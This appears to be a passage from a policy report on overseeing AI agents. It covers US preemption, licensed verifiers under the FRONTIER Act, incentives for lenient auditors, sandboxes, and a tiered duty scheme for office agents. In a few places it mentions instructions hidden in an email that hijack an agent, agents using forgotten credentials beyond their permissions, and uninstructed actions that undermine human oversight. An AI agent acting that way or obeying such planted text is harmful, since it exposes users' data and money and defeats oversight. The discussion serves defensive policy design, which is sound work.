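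### Federal agencies, state attorneys general and CAISI

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. Federal agencies apply older laws in their own fields. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes false claims about its agent, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination in hiring. Bank regulators supervise banks' use of agents, though their latest guidance on models leaves agents out.

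CAISI has the most relevant technical expertise of the federal bodies but the least power over companies. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write standards, but it cannot demand access to a model or fine anyone.

State attorneys general are responsible for most enforcement of laws written specifically for AI. For example, they can sue under California's SB-53 and the Texas act. Other state bodies also have a role, as in Illinois, where the Human Rights Act has since January 2026 required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring and prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect. An applicant to a Chicago firm that uses an AI agent in hiring could therefore complain to the state's human rights department, but the department does not supervise the agent's developer as such.

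The FRONTIER Act would add a federal enforcer for the largest developers, according to the Office of Lori Trahan. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The US Attorney General could seek penalties. State attorneys general who opted in could do the same, even where states could no longer write their own rules.

### The preemption dispute

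The December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

Only Congress can displace state laws directly, and proposals in Congress have become steadily narrower. The discussion draft of June 2026 would have displaced state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' rules on their own use of AI. Revisions proposed on 19 November would also preserve stronger state laws.

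Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has a separate framework for frontier AI. Londoño (2026) reviewed it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is a single statute that preempts state law.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys in a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Cantwell's framework now matters more because she is well placed to chair the committee from January. The FRONTIER Act, like other pending bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will still need Republican votes for most legislation in the Senate, and President Trump can veto a bill that leaves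 too much to the states. State laws will therefore probably remain the main American rules on frontier AI for much of 2027.

### One national rule or a federal floor

The case for a single national rule is strongest for the models themselves. A laboratory offers the same model in every state and cannot sensibly train fifty versions. After an incident, it already faces different deadlines in California and New York, and each new state law could add another form while engineers are still trying to contain the agent. Londoño calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The federal government also has intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons that states lack. A strict law in California can also shape products nationwide, although people in other states had no vote on it.

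Supporters of a federal floor, which states could exceed, can reply that three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not yet passed one. If a federal rule is the maximum, a mistake in it stays in place until Congress acts again. States can often fix their mistakes sooner. Colorado replaced its AI Act before the law took effect, although businesses that had prepared for the old law may see this as an argument for a federal maximum. Federal law already sets floors for the minimum wage and health privacy. A developer that dislikes variation can follow the strictest rule everywhere.

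These arguments support a single reporting form and deadline, which would save work without weakening protection, especially if state attorneys general received the reports. A floor makes more sense for the duties that determine how safe a model must be, because nobody yet knows whether the federal requirements would be adequate.

For agents outside the frontier tier, the wording of the preemption clause matters more than the general principle. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would change little for a Chicago firm that uses an agent to shortlist job applicants, because Illinois could keep its hiring rules. It might affect integrators, however, because the clause protects "AI developers" and a court could read its reference to incident reporting broadly. Illinois might then be unable to make an integrator report an agent that broke into a stranger's server, while the federal reporting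 duty would apply only to frontier developers. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing a state duty only where the same company has a corresponding federal one.

A federal floor would let states regulate such agents, but an integrator with a dozen programmers could then face different rules on logs, labels and incident reports in each state. It would find them harder to manage than a large laboratory would. A general suspension of state AI laws would remove that burden, but it could also leave ordinary agents with no AI-specific rules, since the federal proposals focus on frontier developers.

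### Canada's divided authority

Canada's constitution divides responsibility for AI agents between the provinces and the federal government. Provinces regulate most contracts, employment and consumer sales, while the federal government is responsible for matters such as banking and criminal law. No regulator at either level supervises AI agents as a category.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner can investigate a company under PIPEDA but cannot fine it. Quebec's privacy regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. This requirement does not apply to banks, because federal law governs employment there.

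Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In their open letter, The Future Society and its partners ask EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate without being able to bind one another. A similar board for AI could help authorities share warnings when an agent developed in one country breaks into systems in another. Each country would still need an authority that could act on those warnings, and Canada has no federal AI regulator.

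## Government-licensed private verifiers

An authority that cannot hire enough specialists can have private firms do some of the checking. Governments already do this with company accounts and, in Europe, with many medical devices. The FRONTIER Act would extend the practice to AI by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

### What auditors, evaluators and IVOs check

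Suppose the laboratory behind the office agent has published a safety framework. In it, the laboratory promises to test each new model for one day to see whether it can break into computers, and to keep the model off the internet during the test.

An auditor checks whether the laboratory kept these promises. If the test dates and network settings were in order, she would have to report that the laboratory complied, even if she thought one day was far too short. An evaluator tests the model itself. He might find that it completes 30 of 40 break-in tasks and leave the laboratory to decide what to do about it. An IVO judges whether the laboratory's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, so it could conclude that the laboratory followed its plan exactly and that the plan was inadequate.

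The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to have a yearly compliance audit. The developer and the auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Only very large developers would also need an IVO. The IVO could subcontract model testing to a specialist evaluator but would remain responsible for the assessment.

### Regulatory markets

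The idea comes from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their scheme, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete on price and method, while the government checks their results and withdraws licences from those that fail.

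Private verifiers could change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and they could pay specialists more than a ministry can. Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers.

The scheme depends on an outcome that a government can measure. It could count crashes per million kilometres for driverless delivery vans and compare the private regulators after a year. No similar record exists for AI catastrophes, so the government would have to judge an IVO mostly by its methods.

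### How the FRONTIER Act's licences would work

IVOs first appeared in Congress in June 2026, in section 112 of a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft preceded the FRONTIER Act, whose July text, listed on LegiScan, sets out the procedure in more detail.

1. A firm that wants a licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan describes the benchmarks and methods the firm would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it, and who would do the work.
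2. The Under Secretary grants the licence if the firm has shown that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.
3. Each very large developer hires a licensed IVO. It has until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for clients, or 90 days after it first counts as very large, whichever is later.
4. The developer gives the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose narrow security rules, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
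5. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Its lead assessor signs a statement that the report is accurate and that the IVO has no conflict of interest.

If an IVO submitted a report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe how it was responding to the recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether that response was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

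A developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the July text does not require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, and leaves it to later regulations to decide when corrective action becomes mandatory. Unless those regulations are strict, a developer could comply by replying every six months that it disagrees.

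If an IVO learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must file a new report within seven days. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then consider an emergency order.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if

- its plan was materially misleading,
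- it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or failed in its other duties under the Act,
- it lost its independence from the industry,
- new technology made its methods obsolete, or
- a model it had verified did not achieve acceptable mitigation.

An IVO can keep its licence in the last case if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and can show that the developer is to blame for not adopting it. This gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find. It may also encourage them to recommend every conceivable precaution, which would make the important ones harder to find.

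Much depends on the Under Secretary of Commerce who would grant and revoke the licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this official would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce and, unlike the department's other under secretaries, would not need Senate confirmation.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which would now guarantee verifiers' access and have the government assign verifiers to developers. The July text lets each developer choose its own. Trahan released a section-by-section summary on 19 November but had not yet released the full text, according to Targeted News Service.

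### When mitigation counts as acceptable

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Lori Trahan summarises this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the harms.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, half the value of the benefits, so the mitigation is acceptable.

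Now suppose that a further safeguard costing $500 million a year would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%. It would reduce expected damage by $9 billion, to $1 billion. The developer could pass the test without it, because the test compares total benefits with total risk, and the benefits already outweighed the risk. A very useful model can therefore pass with poor safeguards.

The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If the real chance of disaster were 3%, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the same model would fail. No method can reliably tell a 1% risk of an unprecedented event from a 3% risk. A firm that specialises in AI safety also has no particular skill in forecasting a model's economic benefits, so the developer would probably supply that forecast.

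Some comparison like this is hard to avoid, because a rule against any catastrophic risk would ban every frontier model, including those that help develop medicines. Congress could improve the test by also requiring each safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. American courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent.

### Outside checks in the states, Europe and the laboratories

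California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an earlier attempt to give private verifiers a legal role. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems at the developer's request. In the original version, a certificate would have given the developer a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill did not pass.

Virginia lawmakers also began with a licensing scheme. An earlier text from the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had the state's chief information officer write the licensing rules, including those for revoking a verifier's licence. The law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April replaced this with a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a joint commission until 1 November 2026 to report on matters such as the cost of a framework for IVOs and, if it recommended one,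 the feasibility of licensing. Fathom (2026) called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation and noted the votes of 84–14 and 40–0. Those margins are weak evidence of support for IVOs, because lawmakers find it much easier to vote for a study than for a licensing regime.

Illinois chose audits in SB-315, one of the three state laws that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets.

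Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers must have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A provider may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Evaluators need no licence, and they do not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

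Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

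| Measure | Outside check | Licence for the checker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit for large developers; IVO as well for very large ones | For IVOs only | Bill before House committees |
| California SB 813 | Certification at the developer's request | Yes | Did not pass |
| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | None yet | Under study | Enacted April 2026 |
| Illinois SB-315 | Audit | No | Enacted 2026 |
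| EU Code of Practice | External testing of models, with exceptions | No | Voluntary, in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluation | No | Not introduced |

Meanwhile, the laboratories have given some assessors access by contract. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

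OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

An assessor who works on site can notice things that a six-monthly report would miss, and may well see more day-to-day detail than an IVO would. However, this access depends on the companies' consent, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings.

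### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

A firm that depends on a client for its fees has a reason to keep the client happy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year were eventually downgraded. Falling house prices explain part of the downgrades, since even an honest agency could have underestimated how far prices would fall.

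A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat isolates the effect of the incentive better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but independent staff who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

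The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for Trahan's November revision, but it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning verifiers would achieve if the developer still negotiated the fee. Under a full version of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a fund and the Under Secretary would set the fees.

The threat of losing a licence is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are lenient. Suppose one IVO approves models with a 1% yearly risk of disaster and another accepts only 0.1%. After five years, both would most likely have a perfect record, since the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 95% for the lenient IVO and 99.5% for the strict one.

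The Under Secretary would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly, as the researchers in Gujarat did. The July text lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. In the United States, a public board has inspected the auditors of listed companies in a similar way since the Enron scandal. Its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, paid auditors still need outside checks after twenty years of inspections.

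### Too few qualified firms

The law can require more private checking than the market can supply, as happened with medical devices in Europe. Manufacturers of most higher-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private firm approved by a national authority. Stricter rules applied from 2021, and the notified bodies had to qualify again. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because it feared hospitals would run short of devices.

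The FRONTIER Act would create far less demand because only a handful of developers are large enough to need an IVO. An IVO could also subcontract specialised work. Pay should be less of an obstacle to hiring than it is for the EU's AI Office, since private evaluators such as METR already pay far more.

The supply of verifiers is also a problem. Many of the people who can do this work learned it at an AI laboratory, and a strict rule on independence from the industry could exclude them. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only two firms held licences, the Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke either licence, because the other firm might not be able to take on the extra clients. Having the government assign verifiers would also make little difference with only two firms to choose from.

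Under the July text, no developer has to hire an IVO until a year after one with spare capacity is licensed, so if no firm ever qualifies, the duty never begins. This avoids a backlog like Europe's, but it gives an administration that dislikes the law an easy way to suspend it. The bill does require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand. A fixed date after which government staff would do the assessments themselves would be a stronger safeguard.

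### What verifiers get to see

An honest, competent verifier can still be wrong if the company controls the evidence. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, inspected PIP repeatedly but announced its visits, and employees hid the silicone before the inspectors arrived. About 400,000 women worldwide received PIP's implants. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

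An AI laboratory could hide problems even more easily. It could run the best-behaved version of a model, or give the IVO a summary that omits the alarming test runs. A verifier could also miss problems that nobody meant to hide. One who interviewed only the leaders who handled OpenAI's security incident in July might have learned nothing about the warning signs that another team noticed in May.

The bill gives IVOs a broad right of access, backed by the daily penalties. This works when an IVO knows what to request, but it helps less when the IVO doesn't suspect that a document exists. In those cases, the IVO needs employees who are willing to talk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The June discussion draft had a section protecting them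 from retaliation. Under the July text, an employee could still report a critical safety incident confidentially, as any member of the public could, but hiding records from an IVO is not such an incident.

Records matter as much as access. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen. Accountants do not let a company reconstruct its invoices at year-end. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but that does not guarantee a record of who approved a risky test and what they knew at the time. For agents, such a record could use the same linked entries that trace a wrong payment, stored where the team running the test cannot edit them.

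### Licences and legal liability

Critics of private verification also fear that developers will use it to avoid liability in court. SB 813 would have explicitly given certified developers legal protection. Its supporters wanted developers to have an incentive to apply, since certification was voluntary. But a person injured by a certified agent could have lost their claim because of an assessment they had no part in, carried out by a firm the developer had chosen.

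American medical device law offers a useful comparison. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a device blocks many state-law claims against its manufacturer. The Food and Drug Administration spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. A quicker procedure for devices similar to existing ones took about 20 hours, and in 1996 the court had refused to give the same protection to manufacturers that used it. If verification is to limit an AI developer's liability, the review should at least be closer to 1,200 hours than to 20, and the developer should not choose the reviewer.

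The FRONTIER Act does not need such an incentive, because very large developers would have to hire an IVO. The July text gives developers no immunity. A developer could still show a jury favourable IVO reports as evidence that it took reasonable care, which seems fair as long as the victim can use the unfavourable ones, including any parts the developer redacted from the public versions.

The bill would give a licensed IVO immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. In 2021, by contrast, a Paris appeals court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence towards women with PIP implants.

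The difference exists because a verifier with a few dozen employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and without some protection no insurer would cover it and few firms would apply for a licence. But the July text protects verifiers more than this requires. Its civil penalties for breaches of the verification rules apply to developers, so an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model would risk little more than its licence. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for negligence at, say, ten times its yearly fee from the developer. With a fee of $5 million, the IVO would have $50 million at stake. It could insure that sum, and its insurer would have good reason to ask questions.

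## A hybrid oversight regime for everyday agents

The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would examine a handful of very large developers. The integrator that built the Belgian firm's office agent trains no models, so it would not have to hire a verifier. The AI Act gives the integrator substantial duties only because the agent shortlists applicants. If the agent just bought supplies, most of those duties would not apply. Any oversight of such agents has to be cheap, because there are many of them and most do little harm. Several parts of such an oversight regime already exist.

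### What NIST has produced

NIST, the US standards agency, launched its voluntary programme on agents in February 2026, as outlined in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Since then it has published mostly advice and drafts.

Its identity project has issued two blog posts. In the first, published in August, NIST warned that agents which keep asking for permission teach their users to click "allow" without reading. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that later rounds of the project may cover external agents from untrusted sources, which would matter for the toner negotiation. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, open for comment until 18 December, with a new index for attacks on agents. A shared vocabulary will help people compare incidents but gives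 an integrator little to comply with.

The most practical document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. The title reflects President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", which Hendrix describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). The document also refers to CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, by what seems to be a new name. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. Several would suit an office: giving the agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list, building a way to stop it quickly, and keeping a channel through which outsiders can report problems.

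The document also defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not they affect an outsider. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. This definition is more useful than the undefined "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act, because nobody has to decide whether a person could still have switched the agent off. But NIST, NSA and CISA treat an attacker's instructions as instructions, so if text hidden in an email made the office agent send sixty CVs to a stranger, that would not in itself be a control incident. A regime for everyday agents would have to count such hijackings as incidents too.

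Security agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued similar advice in May 2026. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) says they advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, treat each agent as a distinct user, and assume that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. All of this is voluntary for the Belgian firm's counterpart in Chicago, but it may not stay entirely voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence procurement requirements and the actions of supervisors.

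### Supervised trials in Europe and the American states

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision, usually with some relief from penalties. The AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one for AI. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2027. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025.

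A company that enters a European sandbox agrees on a plan with the authority, tests its system for a limited time and then receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance. It pays no administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for damage to others. Small companies generally take part free of charge. The sandboxes are open to systems outside the high-risk class, so an authority could already use one to try out rules for purchasing agents. Nugteren recommends trials with several providers at once, followed by standards based on the results. Such a trial could test how two toner suppliers' pricing agents interact before they do so in the market.

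American sandboxes more often suspend a rule. Texas allows tests for up to 36 months, during which participants report quarterly and the state does not punish them for breaking the laws it has waived. Utah negotiates an agreement with each company. In January 2026 it let Doctronic use software to renew routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This is a good pattern for agents generally, because the software gains independence after people have checked real cases. It works less well if the company later replaces the model, unless doctors then review the first 250 renewals again.

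Delaware has the most ambitious plan. A 2025 resolution asked its AI Commission to design a sandbox for agents in corporate governance, and Delaware News expected draft legislation by January 2026. The *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a subcommittee still refining its ideas. The resulting draft, the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house to pass.

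The Delaware proposal would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a company run by an AI agent. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) says an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued. A supportive article in Fortune (2026) lists the safeguards. The programme excludes banking and ends after 30 months, consumer protection and criminal law apply in full, and the state can shut a system down. An AIC must hold capital tied to its liability, and only participants that follow the rules keep limited liability. The article argues that without such a scheme, companies run by agents will move offshore, out of reach of any court.

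The capital requirement partly answers the objection that an agent with legal personality could leave its victims with nothing, but how well it does so depends on the amount. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that legal scholars are still unsure who would be responsible for an agent's bad behaviour. In October, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The plan was still only a proposal as of 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

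A trial of this size might also produce less evidence than its supporters hope. If 20 companies took part for the full 30 months (50 company-years), and serious failures happened on average once every 100 company-years, the chance of seeing none would be about 61%, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. An AIC would also reveal little about most businesses, which use agents under a human manager.

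### Continuous oversight, registries and insurance

Agents keep changing after a sandbox ends, so the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, wants oversight to continue while an agent is in use. In a policy brief summarised in ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), the committee calls for control features that work during operation and for amendments to the AI Act.

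The principle is right, but continuous oversight could take many forms. At one extreme, a regulator would receive a live copy of every agent's log, including the correspondence of the small businesses that use agents. A few weekly counts would provide most of the oversight needed: how many payments the software blocked, how many approvals a manager refused, and how often someone gave the agent new permissions. If an integrator's 300 customers normally have six blocked payments a week in total, and that number rises to 90 after a model update, the regulator can tell that something has changed without reading anyone's email.

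With a registry, the authority would know whom to ask. The EU database covers high-risk systems, and Senator Warner's draft bill would create an American registry of trusted agents. For everyday agents, it makes sense to register products rather than individual copies, which users constantly create and delete. An entry could list the integrator, the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the contact for incidents. Nugteren adds that outside certifiers could confirm such properties, so that another company's software could check them before doing business.

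Insurers could do some of the checking, and they have a reason to do it well because they pay for mistakes. Suppose one firm in 200 suffers a €60,000 loss from its agent each year. The expected loss is €300 per firm, and adding 50% for costs and profit would make the premium €450. An insurer could charge less for an agent with a spending cap. But premiums only reflect harms that lead to claims. An applicant who never learns why she was rejected will not make a claim, so the premium for a biased recruitment agent might be no higher than for a fair one. Cover is also uncertain, because since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

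### Sorting agents by what they can do

To combine these parts, a legislature would first need a way to separate agents that deserve attention from those that don't. The AI Act's risk classes depend on intended purpose, which an integrator can largely determine through its own marketing material. Nugteren discusses a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues to automatically classify any highly autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. She considers the principle worth pursuing but would also look at whether an agent acts unprompted and how sensitive its tools are.

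An agent's tools are a better starting point for oversight than its autonomy, because autonomy is a matter of degree, while anyone can inspect the list of permissions in a settings file. Safin and Balta rank agents by what they can affect. Their scale runs from software that only works on text a user supplies, through agents that can read outside sources or make easily reversed changes, to agents that can make payments and alter official records. The scale does not distinguish an agent that reads the weather forecast from one that reads job applications, so a regulator would also have to account for the sensitivity of the data.

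Four powers seem to matter most:

- spending money or committing the user to a contract,
- reading sensitive data, such as applications or medical letters,
- doing something to other people that is hard to undo, such as rejecting them or deleting their records, and
- starting other agents or giving them permissions.

An agent with none of these powers would belong to a basic tier. An agent with one power under a hard limit would belong to a limited tier, and an agent with two or more powers, or one power without a limit, would belong to a broad tier. The software could work out the tier and show it whenever someone connects a new tool. The classification would then depend on the customer's actual set-up, which the integrator cannot know at the time of sale.

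The power to start other agents needs its own rule. If an agent with a €500 limit could start ten others with the same limit, the eleven agents together could spend €5,500. New agents' spending should therefore count toward their parent's limit. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to reduce authority as one piece of software passes it to the next.

The tier must also reflect everything the agent can access. NIST warns that an agent with narrow permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them. An agent that runs under the manager's own computer account can do whatever she can, so it belongs in the broad tier even if its only job is to write slides.

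### Duties, checks and triggers

The amounts, periods and rates in this design are assumptions, and a legislature would need trial data to set them properly.

| Tier | Duties | Who checks, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A stop button; a log kept for six months | The authority, after a complaint |
| Limited | Also a limit enforced outside the model, a separate identity for the agent, a log kept for 12 months and incident reports | An accredited tester checks the product once a year; the user samples the log once a year |
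| Broad | Also approval or a delay before acts that are hard to undo, and insurance | The tester also repeats the attack tests after each change of model; the user samples the log every quarter; the authority makes random inspections |

The tester would examine the integrator's product once for all customers. It would try to exceed the payment limit, plant instructions in an email and press the stop button mid-task. These tests have clear results, which makes a tester's work easier to verify than an IVO's judgement about catastrophic risk. To keep the testers honest, the authority could assign them and repeat a few of their tests, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

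Public officials would step in after particular events:

- an agent enters an outsider's system without permission,
- one incident harms more than 50 people or costs outsiders more than €50,000,
- three customers of the same product report the same failure within 90 days, or
- a provider fails to report an incident within 72 hours.

The authority could then demand logs and order a proportionate remedy. Often it would only need to make the integrator disable one capability in every copy of the product. If an agent had started paying fake invoices, for example, the integrator could cut off its access to payments that afternoon and let it keep sorting the mail.

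### Letting incident data change the tiers

No one yet knows whether reading medical letters is more dangerous in practice than spending €500. Regulators should therefore revise the tiers as incidents accumulate, but a rise in a small number of incidents may be due to chance. Suppose a regulator expects two reportable incidents a year per 1,000 purchasing agents. Among 500 agents it would expect one, and it would see two or more in about a quarter of years by chance alone. Among 5,000 it would expect ten. Twenty or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 years, so if the regulator saw that many, it could reasonably tighten the duties for that kind of agent.

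Counting reported incidents also makes an honest integrator with good monitoring look worse than a careless one that notices nothing. Aviation faced the same problem, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar rule would work well for near-misses involving agents. Random inspections would then reveal which integrators were underreporting.

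Regulators should be able to relax duties too. If three years of data showed that purchasing agents with a spending cap almost never harmed outsiders, regulators could move those agents to the basic tier. The legislature would set the minimum and maximum duties in advance, so that an official could not turn a requirement for a stop button into a licensing system.

### The office agent under the tiers

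The office agent can spend money, read applications and reject people, so it would be in the broad tier. Suppose the integrator sells it to 300 firms with a default limit of €500 per commitment and €1,000 a day.

That limit would have stopped the order for 1,000 chairs at €60,000, but also the correct order for ten chairs at €600 and the twelve-month toner contract at €1,080. Such interruptions are unavoidable with this safeguard, but they should happen a few times a week at most. The limit would have helped less with the box of pens for €1,900, which the manager approved after six seconds. The approval screen should show what the firm paid last time. If a hidden instruction took over the agent and nobody looked for three days, the firm would lose at most €3,000.

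The agent would have to wait 24 hours before sending an applicant a rejection. Suppose it marks 50 of the 60 applicants for rejection on Thursday morning. If someone notices that afternoon that it misread the job description, all 50 emails are still in the queue. The delay gives people a day to cancel rejections that would be hard to undo once sent. It doesn't help if nobody checks the emails before they go out, so they should stay in the queue until the manager has reviewed them. Article 22 of the GDPR would usually require her to take a real part in these decisions anyway. Reviewing the 50 applications at three minutes each would take her two and a half hours.

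At 400 actions a day over 65 working days, the agent's quarterly log contains 26,000 actions. If the manager checked 200 at random and 1% of all actions were wrong, she would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.1% were wrong, her chance would fall to 18%. She should therefore check everything the software blocked before the random sample.

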